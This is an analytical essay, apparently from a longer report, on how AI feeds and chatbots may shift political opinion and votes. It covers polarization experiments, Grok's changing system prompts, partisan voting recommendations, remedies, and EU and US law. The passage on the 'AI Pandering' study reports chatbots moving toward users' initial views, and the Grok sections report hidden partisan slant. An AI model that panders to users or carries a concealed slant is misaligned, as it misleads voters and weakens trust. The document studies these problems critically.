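Friendlier relations between neighbours have some value in themselves. The company will probably also claim that calmer citizens are better defenders of democracy. McCoy and Somer (2024), in *Affective Polarization and Democratic Backsliding*, see strong evidence that hostility and backsliding (the gradual weakening of democratic institutions) are interlinked. But a link doesn't show that reducing hostility would protect those institutions. Gessler and Wunsch (2026), in *A new regime divide*, explore whether backsliding instead makes people more hostile, focusing on the opposition.

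Experiments can test whether reducing partisan animosity also improves attitudes toward democracy. In *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes*, Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) tested three treatments on 8,385 people and found the result stated in the title. In a larger experiment, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) assigned 32,059 American partisans to treatments such as watching a video of political opponents bonding. The last column of the table shows whether the treatments that most reduced animosity also most improved the other attitudes.

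| Attitude | Treatments that reduced it, out of 25 | Correlation with the effect on animosity |
|---|---|---|
| Animosity towards the other party's supporters | 23 | – |
| Support for undemocratic practices, such as rejecting a lost election | 6 | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | 5 | −0.02 |
| Willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates | 6 | 0.56 |

Academics who study polarization had predicted a correlation of 0.46 for both undemocratic practices and violence. Three treatments reduced animosity while increasing support for undemocratic practices, including one that asked people to write about someone they liked in the other party.

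The company's best evidence is the 0.56. People who dislike the other party less may be readier to abandon a candidate of their own who breaks the rules. But only the four treatments with the largest effects on animosity, about 9 to 10 points, also clearly reduced support for undemocratic candidates, and the altered feeds narrowed the gap in warmth by only 1.5 points. Correcting people's exaggerated beliefs about how undemocratic their opponents are may be a more direct way to protect democracy. In the megastudy, it cut support for undemocratic practices by 5.8 points. That gain may not last either, since two weeks later the effects on undemocratic practices had shrunk to about 7% of their original size, compared with 32% for animosity.

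The answer also seems to depend on the country. University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous* describes an experiment in nine democracies that asked people to list things they had in common with their political opponents. Where this made people warmer toward their opponents, they generally became less willing to discriminate against them and more supportive of democratic principles. The United States was an exception, and in Italy several attitudes got worse even though people warmed to their opponents. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American hostility may be too high for an experiment to reduce, but 23 treatments in the megastudy did reduce it. Perhaps hostility and democratic norms are less connected in the United States, in which case the invented company would have to measure both there.

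Less polarization isn't always better, either. Using surveys from 2016 and 2017, Janssen and Turkenburg (2024), in *Breaking free from linear assumptions*, found that support for democracy in Germany, the UK and the US was highest among moderately polarized people. It was lower among people who felt little for or against any party, and among the most hostile. In Germany and the UK, the average person was less polarized than the people whose support was highest. These are correlations, so they don't prove that calming such a person does harm, but they give the company a reason to check whether its ranking calmed the angriest users or made indifferent ones care even less.

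The company could make a more modest claim that fits most of this evidence, which is that its feed might make compromise a little easier. *Does affective polarization contribute to democratic backsliding in America*, a review of research, finds little sign of a direct link between the two but concludes that hostility has probably made democracy work less well. In the megastudy, treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce opposition to cooperation between the parties, with a correlation of 0.60. But making compromise a little easier is a much smaller benefit than saving democracy, and it is harder to justify changing an election result for it.

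### Conflict over a just grievance

In *A review and provocation*, Kreiss and McGregor (2023) argue that polarization looks like a central threat to democracy only if one ignores inequality. Groups that struggle for equality often cause polarization, because other people resist their demands.

Suppose officials in one region of the invented country have been removing members of a minority from the electoral roll. The people affected write furious posts naming the officials, who reply politely that they are updating their records. The new ranking applies the same standard of tone to everyone, even though only one group has lost its vote, so it moves the furious posts down and the polite ones up. Fewer people hear about the removals, hostility falls, and the removals continue.

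Defenders can reply that a complaint doesn't need insults, and that a feed can demote threats without hiding accusations. Stray and colleagues say they aimed to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it. But their most similar algorithm also demoted "moral outrage", which is a normal response to losing one's vote. An auditor could check whether the feed hides accusations by collecting accurate reports of official wrongdoing, some calm and some angry, and measuring how many people saw each before and after the change. Deciding which grievances are just would still require a moral judgement that the company has no special competence to make.

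### Do chatbots draw people towards the truth?

A chatbot's operator may instead claim that its users end up closer to the facts or to expert opinion. According to AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus*, the writer Dan Williams calls language models a "technocratising" force. In his view, chatbots bring expert opinion to the public in a form people enjoy using, whereas social media gave everyone a platform.

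In a 2026 analysis for the Financial Times, John Burn-Murdoch tested popular chatbots against tens of thousands of answers to political survey questions. All of them nudged people away from extreme positions and towards moderate ones that experts tend to share. But Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered conversations towards the centre-left and Grok towards the centre-right. If a country switched from one chatbot to another, its typical voter might therefore move towards a different party, even though both chatbots moderate their users.

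*AI Pandering*, however, found that chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. AI models played the users, who had various political views but didn't state their ideology. The chatbots also expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. They pandered most to users with extreme views, the people Burn-Murdoch's results suggest they would moderate. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows how chatbots adapt but not what real people come to believe.

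*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) did test real people. Its standard was the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, questions experts, discusses the issue in small groups, and then answers the same survey again. The study took 65 proposals from four such polls and had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots, either about the proposals or, in the control group, about travel. The chatbots were not told to persuade.

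On average, the political conversations tended to move opinion on each proposal in the same direction as the deliberative poll had, while the travel conversations didn't. But the chatbots left the gap between Democrats and Republicans unchanged, whereas the deliberative polls had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. People's views also became slightly more spread out after they talked to a chatbot, though not clearly more than in the control group. An operator could therefore call these conversations a success based on the direction of change, but not if it had promised to bring the parties together.

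Moving people towards expert opinion is a clear benefit only on questions that expertise can answer. Economists may know whether a rent cap would reduce building, but they have no special authority on how many new homes a country should give up so that existing tenants can stay. Even so, factual answers can affect values. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports that people who read ordinary chatbot summaries of history gave slightly more liberal opinions than people who read Wikipedia (average scores of 3.57 and 3.47).

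People may also follow a chatbot that is leading them away from the truth. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as fracking and the death penalty with help from a biased AI. Their views largely converged on its position, even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. So a shift towards the chatbot's position doesn't show that users' views became more accurate. An operator should test factual knowledge and values separately, and report both for each party's supporters. If knowledge rises on both sides, the claim about accuracy is sound. But if values shift among people who learned nothing, the chatbot is changing their views without informing them.

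### What an average leaves out

Suppose the company's only answer to all these doubts is that satisfaction with how the country is run has risen from 55 to 57 out of 100. Half the population supports each party.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction among A's supporters | 60 | 56 |
| Satisfaction among B's supporters | 50 | 58 |
| Average satisfaction | 55 | 57 |
| A's seats | 52 | 49 |
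| B's seats | 48 | 51 |
| Average seats per party | 50 | 50 |

The average rose because B's supporters gained more than A's lost. Some of that gain may be pleasure at winning, in which case the company is counting people's satisfaction with the election result as evidence that the result was good.

Averaging across the parties has a more basic problem. There are always 100 seats, so each seat B gains is one A loses, and the average per party stays at 50 whoever wins. The same is true of vote shares. No such average can show a transfer of power between the parties, so the account of who lost has to list each party separately.

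An operator who picks both the goal and the measure is badly placed to notice this. The invented company chose lower hostility as its goal and a survey of warmth as its measure, neither of which concerns votes. Even honest staff would look at the survey every week, adjust the ranking until the score went up, and have no reason to ask about votes, since the answer could only make the result look worse. Someone who might lose from the policy, such as a researcher acceptable to Party A, would be much more likely to ask.

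### When a mistake takes longer to correct

The defence also has to allow for the possibility that the company is wrong about which party would govern better. The expected value of a decision is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the company has an 80% chance of being right. A correct choice gains 10 units of benefit, and a wrong one loses 20 because it gives the country one term of bad government:

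0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 8 − 4 = +4

That seems to justify the influence. But suppose the company acts in secret, so voters don't know why the bad government keeps winning, and it takes three terms to remove instead of one. The loss triples to 60:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 8 − 12 = −4

The company is just as likely to be right as before. Only the time needed to correct a mistake has changed.

The company could object that secrecy might prolong good government too. If the gain also tripled, to 30, the expected value would be +12. The example is weakest here, but voters can keep a good government without secret help, so secrecy mostly protects bad ones. To claim the +12, the company would have to show that voters would otherwise have voted out a government that was serving them well.

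The check should also compare secrecy with doing the same thing openly. If publishing the rule reduced the gain from 10 to 8 and left the loss at 20, the expected value would fall from +4 to +2.4. But secrecy would be the worse option if it raised the loss above 28, which a delay much shorter than two extra terms could do.

All these numbers need evidence. The 80% should come from a record of past judgements, but being right in eight cases out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. With a loss of 60, the company has to be right about 86% of the time to break even, and ten cases are too few to show whether it is. With one national election every four years, even those ten would take 40 years to collect. Companies get plenty of practice at predicting how a ranking will affect clicks, but that is a different skill from judging election outcomes. The size of the loss might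 come from internal records of how long earlier hidden errors lasted. The gain and the loss also need a common unit, so the company would have to say how many points of warmth between citizens make up for a year of worse government.

### Can legitimacy be one more cost?

An instrumentalist may want to keep the calculation but subtract a penalty for acting without permission. If the penalty is 5, an expected value of +4 becomes −1 and the company should stop. If the expected value were +6, it would become +1 and the company could go ahead.

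It is hard to say how much acting without permission should count against the outcome. Lechterman discusses the idea that people ruled by an AI would feel alienated from laws they had no part in making, even if the laws served them well, and concedes that nobody knows how much weight this deserves. Asking the public wouldn't produce one answer. In a 2021 survey he cites, more than 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 31% of British respondents. The company could also count the same harm twice. If the harm of acting without permission is that people lose trust when they find out, that loss is one of the ordinary results and may already have been counted with them.

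Proceduralists have a deeper objection, that whatever penalty the calculation assigns to influencing an election, a large enough benefit would outweigh it and give the company permission. A judge who takes a bribe can't make up for it with an unusually wise sentence, because the bribe removed the judge's right to decide the case. On this view, the company must have the authority to influence the election before it calculates expected value. Expected value can then help it choose among the policies it has a right to adopt, such as different published rules against insults.

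An instrumentalist who rejects that order can still present the calculation more honestly by reporting how much harm acting without permission would have to do to reverse the result. In the example, that threshold is 4 units, less than half the gain from a correct choice. Someone other than the company should judge whether the true harm is greater.

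## Establishing who is responsible and choosing a remedy

An operator may have chosen a slant, discovered it and kept it, or never known about it, and each calls for a different response. In the invented case, only the company's records can show when the shift of votes from A to B became deliberate.

### Evidence that someone chose a slant

The table ranks the usual evidence of intent or knowledge, with the strongest first.

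| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A written instruction or source code that favours one side | Someone put the slant there | The published version may differ from the one in use |
| A change log with names, dates and reasons | Who made a change and what prompted it | The company writes the log and can omit the real reason |
| Internal tests and messages | What managers knew, and when | A company that never tests has nothing to hand over |
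| Staff testimony | Reasons that nobody wrote down | Witnesses forget, and some have grudges |
| Behaviour that shifts after an update | The update probably caused the slant | The shift may have surprised the company too |
| Slanted output on a single date | The slant exists | Many causes produce the same output |

The relative importance of the evidence can change with the case. An email from the analyst reporting the movement to B would matter more than any line of code, because the code doesn't refer to any party.

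Companies can delete logs and messages, so a regulator should order them to keep records before arguing about what the records mean. In January 2025, the European Commission ordered X to preserve internal documents about changes to its recommender system for the rest of the year.

### Grok's changing instructions

Grok is a well-documented example because its developer, Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), began publishing the chatbot's system prompts in May 2025, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, an employee had added a line on the subject without permission. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that someone had also tampered with the prompt in February.

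Later changes followed complaints from Musk. In June, after Grok said that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July, the prompt included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers. When reporters asked which side had been more violent since 2016, the May version declined to answer without neutral statistics, while the July version named the left. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a similar sequence. Grok called misinformation the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok then named low fertility instead, which is one of Musk's concerns.

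The New York Times tested the changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under its past system prompts. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) notes that by 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, but about a third had moved left. A version sold to businesses without the extra instructions gave more neutral answers.

For the questions Musk complained about, the records include his complaint, a promise to act, and a different answer from the chatbot soon afterwards. For the question about violence, they also include a dated instruction. This is strong evidence that those answers were changed deliberately. The evidence is weaker for the other questions, because someone who wanted a conservative chatbot would not have moved a third of its answers to the left.

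A public log also lets outsiders check a company's excuses. After Grok praised Hitler in early July, xAI said an outdated instruction had slipped into the prompt, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok’s horrific behavior*. The instruction told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. A week later, on 15 July, the company restored an earlier prompt that again allowed such statements. Even if the first case was a mistake, the second is much harder to explain as one.

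Some of the instructions were harder to classify. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users blamed an instruction telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. The instruction names no party, and whoever wrote it could sincerely have wanted a more sceptical chatbot. The guideline that tilted X's "Explain this post" feature on abortion was worded just as generally. To show that xAI wanted the tilt in either case, an investigator would need a message expressing that intent, or a test result that managers had seen and ignored.

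### Why output rarely proves intent

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Its system prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views*. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that Grok had been instructed to search for Musk's opinions, partly because it readily repeated its system prompt. xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and that xAI had built it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

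A larger test shows how similar outputs can have different causes. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models through their APIs whom to vote for in 479 US races, and required a single name for each. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts from three attempts at each race.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
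| Answers naming a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Share of those choosing the model's usual party | 97% Democratic | 92% Republican |

The 92% in the headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) excludes refusals. Counting refusals, Grok named a Republican in 66% of its answers.

The researchers then tested the models on 30 races with web search off. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races, while Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who led the study, concluded that GPT's preference came from its training and Grok's from its searches. Grok's search results included a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of answers. But the follow-up also gave the models the candidates' names, so search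 may not explain the whole difference.

Neither result shows that anyone intended the slant. GPT may have absorbed its preference from its training text, and Grok's search tool may rank certain sites highly. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. Parikh suspects these were hidden instructions, but they could also be routine directions for using the search tool. Musk's donations of more than $445 million in support of Republicans suggest a motive, but they don't prove that he acted on it. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, so the test is also weak evidence of what most voters see.

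An investigator can compare models from rival companies and, if they share a slant, should look first for a common cause. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during Japan's 2026 election. If a profile included opposition to amending the constitution, the chance of a recommendation for the Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, although other parties held the same position. The three American companies are unlikely to have all wanted to help Japanese communists. Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to the party's open website, which the models could access while major newspapers blocked them. The models also frequently treated the party's newspaper as independent journalism.

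A chatbot's output can also make a partisan operator look innocent. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, the chatbot Arya frequently gave left-leaning answers even though it was marketed around Christian and conservative values.

### Choosing among the remedies

**Disclosure** is the least intrusive remedy. If it identifies the slant, voters can discount the slant and rivals can answer it, but the operator can still reach just as many people.

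**User control** means letting people choose another feed or switch off a feature. Those who like the operator's version can keep it, but most people don't change the default.

**Restoring a baseline** reverses the operator's decision, so it is attractive when a company finds an accidental effect early. But the accounts that the new ranking introduced stay in people's feeds afterwards, as they did on X, so the platform should also show users which accounts these are and let them drop them in one step.

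**Independent access** doesn't stop anything by itself, but without it nobody can tell which other remedy is needed. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that platforms constantly run large experiments but rarely disclose them, and cooperate with only a few selected academics. It proposes using open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build a working feed and test it on real users without asking the company. This is a good way to test a ranking rule before anyone imposes it, but it can't show how X's own ranking affects X's users.

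**Limits during campaigns** could include a freeze on changes to political ranking and system prompts for the last eight weeks, with exceptions for security problems and factual errors. A late change leaves little time for its effects to fade or for rivals to respond. But a freeze also preserves any existing slant, so systems have to be tested for slant before it begins.

Penalties deter operators who expect to gain from concealment. If a hidden slant is worth 10 million to an operator and regulators catch one in five, any fine below 50 million still leaves the operator with a profit on average. Heavy fines for accidental slants would discourage companies from testing for partisan effects, because a company that never tests can always plead ignorance. A better rule would punish companies for hiding a known effect or refusing to test, and be lenient with those that report their own mistakes.

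| Kind of influence | Start with | If that isn't enough | Usually a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open advocacy | The sponsor's name and spending | Spending limits that bind every party | Restoring a baseline, since B is entitled to campaign |
| Disclosed slant | A clear label and an easy alternative | Independent access, especially if the operator dominates its market | Punishing the opinion itself |
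| Hidden slant | Preserving records, removing the slant and telling those affected | Penalties that rise with knowledge and duration | Relying on users to switch it off |
| Unintended side effect | An independent test, with results for each party | Changing the rule or restoring a baseline | Penalties, unless the operator knew or refused to look |

The hypothetical platform starts in the last row and moves to the row above when its managers decide to say nothing. Removing the slant does not necessarily require dropping the rule against insults. If both parties' supporters accept the rule once they know its effects, the managers could keep it and still face a penalty for staying silent.

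### European law

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including actual or foreseeable harm to electoral processes. They must also pay for independent audits and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request internal data to study these risks. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for violations that included obstructing researchers' access to public data but did not concern partisan ranking.

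The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the distortion is unintended, so a regulator needn't prove that the operator wanted the harm. But the regulator would have to show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. The Act also doesn't settle whether a changed vote counts as significant harm.

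The act also treats any system intended to influence an election or how people vote as high-risk, which means it will need risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027. Party B's labelled chatbot clearly belongs in this category. The re-ranked feed doesn't, because nobody designed it to influence votes. The assistant with hidden instructions is harder to classify, because the act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider states in instructions, marketing and technical documents. A dishonest operator could try to escape the category by leaving the real purpose out.

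Separate EU rules on political advertising have applied since October 2025. They cover messages from political actors and any others designed to influence a vote. They require a label naming the sponsor, restrict targeting based on personal data, and bar sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Parties there lost a way to campaign openly, while the companies kept ranking unpaid posts as before.

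Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that these laws don't cover AI mediation. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their testing, but it is unclear whether they must test for bias in edited posts. Developers of the largest models must also reduce systemic risks, but biased edits probably don't count as one. A tool for polishing posts is outside the rules for AI intended to influence voting, and mostly outside the labelling rules for AI-generated text. The Digital Services Act mentions elections, but the researchers doubt that judges would count biased edits as a systemic risk without evidence that they affect votes. They conclude that a platform can legally bias its users' posts.

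Their argument is convincing for the AI Act but less so for the Digital Services Act, where a foreseeable effect is enough to require an assessment. The Commission could reasonably ask X to assess "Explain this post" without first proving that the feature had changed any votes. Peters and colleagues read both laws more broadly, as requiring assessment of AI that influences elections, but point out that no standard audit exists. A company can therefore comply by using a test it designed itself. Enforcement is also uncertain. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform has withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body for researchers' access to data.

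### American law and the definition of neutrality

The US Constitution protects much of what EU law tries to regulate. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court returned both cases to lower courts without a final ruling on either law. But the majority reasoned that compiling a feed like Facebook's is expression, and that a state can't override a private company's choices merely to produce a better balance of opinions.

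The majority left open whether this protects a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether it would protect decisions a company hands over to AI. An operator might therefore have more constitutional protection for a slant it chose than for one nobody intended, which is roughly the reverse of how most people would assign blame. Disclosure laws face obstacles too. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they moderate content such as hate speech and disinformation.

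Government has more freedom when it is the customer. A presidential order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else. Developers of these models may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and they can show compliance partly by disclosing system prompts. This part of the order resembles the distinction between disclosed and hidden slant. But the order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological "dogma", and gives no example from the right.

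This illustrates an argument against letting the state define neutrality:

1. People disagree about what political neutrality means, so an official definition has to favour some answers over others.
2. The government that writes or enforces the definition is also competing in the next election.
3. Officials will tend to notice slants that hurt their own side.
4. Developers who want contracts or fear penalties will adjust their models, possibly for every user.
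5. The power to prevent a slant can therefore produce one, with the authority of the state behind it.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* supports the first step. It finds no widely accepted definition of neutrality and warns against conservative values disguised as neutral ones. For the third, Molloy's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (2026) accuses Vice President JD Vance of attacking AI developers, but not Musk, for pushing their politics. That is an opinion piece, but a Democratic administration would be tempted to do the same in the other direction. The fourth step is the least certain, since a developer could keep a separate version for government.

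The argument favours laws about procedure over laws about content, but it doesn't justify leaving everything to companies, whose managers voters can't remove. A state could require every large operator to publish the political instructions it gives its AI, keep a change log and report how the AI treats each party in tests, without deciding which answers are neutral. If someone must choose the test, a panel whose decisions need votes from rival parties would be harder to capture than a ministry.

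### What the companies promise

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic aims for a model that people across the political spectrum regard as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms, keep its political opinions to itself and stay accurate on sensitive subjects. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks for an objective point of view and forbids the model to steer users towards its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or omission. An assistant that praised B's 40,000 homes and left out the rents would meet neither standard.

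Claude's constitution and the Model Spec differ more on power. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help any person or group gain illegitimate power, even if Anthropic makes the request. The constitution suggests judging legitimacy by whether the process is fair, the power is accountable and the action is open. If Claude becomes persuaded that helping someone gain outsized power would be good for the world, it should suspect manipulation. This almost directly answers the invented company's defence, because it makes a convincing story about good results a reason for more caution. The Model Spec contains commitments against using the models for mass manipulation or to erode civic participation, and it restricts political manipulation aimed at particular people or groups, but it says less about what makes power legitimate.

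Each company can rewrite its document, but investigators can still compare a published promise with internal records. American regulators may also be able to avoid defining neutrality, since consumer law already forbids companies to deceive customers about their products. They could act, for example, if the election assistant's home page promises balance but its system prompt favours B.

### Romania's annulled election

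On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom polls had placed far behind, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Declassified intelligence files then described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok and undeclared payments to influencers. The Constitutional Court had confirmed the first-round result on 2 December, but on 6 December it annulled the whole election, with second-round voting already under way abroad. It cited hidden financing and the opaque use of digital technology and AI.

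The court did not estimate how many votes the campaign had moved. Georgescu received about 2.12 million votes and the third-placed candidate about 1.77 million. Without the campaign, Georgescu would have missed the second round only if he had lost roughly 350,000 votes, or one in six, assuming those voters had stayed at home instead. That would be a very large effect compared with those in the experiments on feeds, though not impossible for a little-known candidate. A much smaller effect could have changed who faced him, because fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third.

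It was also unclear who was responsible. Romanian journalists later reported that tax investigators had traced part of the TikTok campaign to money from a rival party, the National Liberals. In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, when violations may have affected the result. It also warned that courts shouldn't rely on classified intelligence alone.

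Romania did not elect a new president until May 2025. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, and another nationalist, George Simion, won the first round with 41% before losing the second to Nicușor Dan. The annulment gave voters who already distrusted the courts another reason to do so, but nobody can say how much of Simion's support came from anger over it.

The court's defenders can reply that waiting was also risky. If Georgescu had taken office and evidence of a decisive effect had emerged a year later, there might have been no lawful way to undo the result, and the new president would have had some influence over the investigation. This is a strong argument for acting before the size of an effect is known, but it supports annulment only if milder measures have failed or come too late. In the weeks before the first round, the authorities could have ordered TikTok to preserve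 its records, label paid posts and suspend fake accounts. If the suspicion had then turned out to be wrong, they could have reversed the labels and suspensions within a day, which they could not do with the annulment of an election in which 9 million people had voted.
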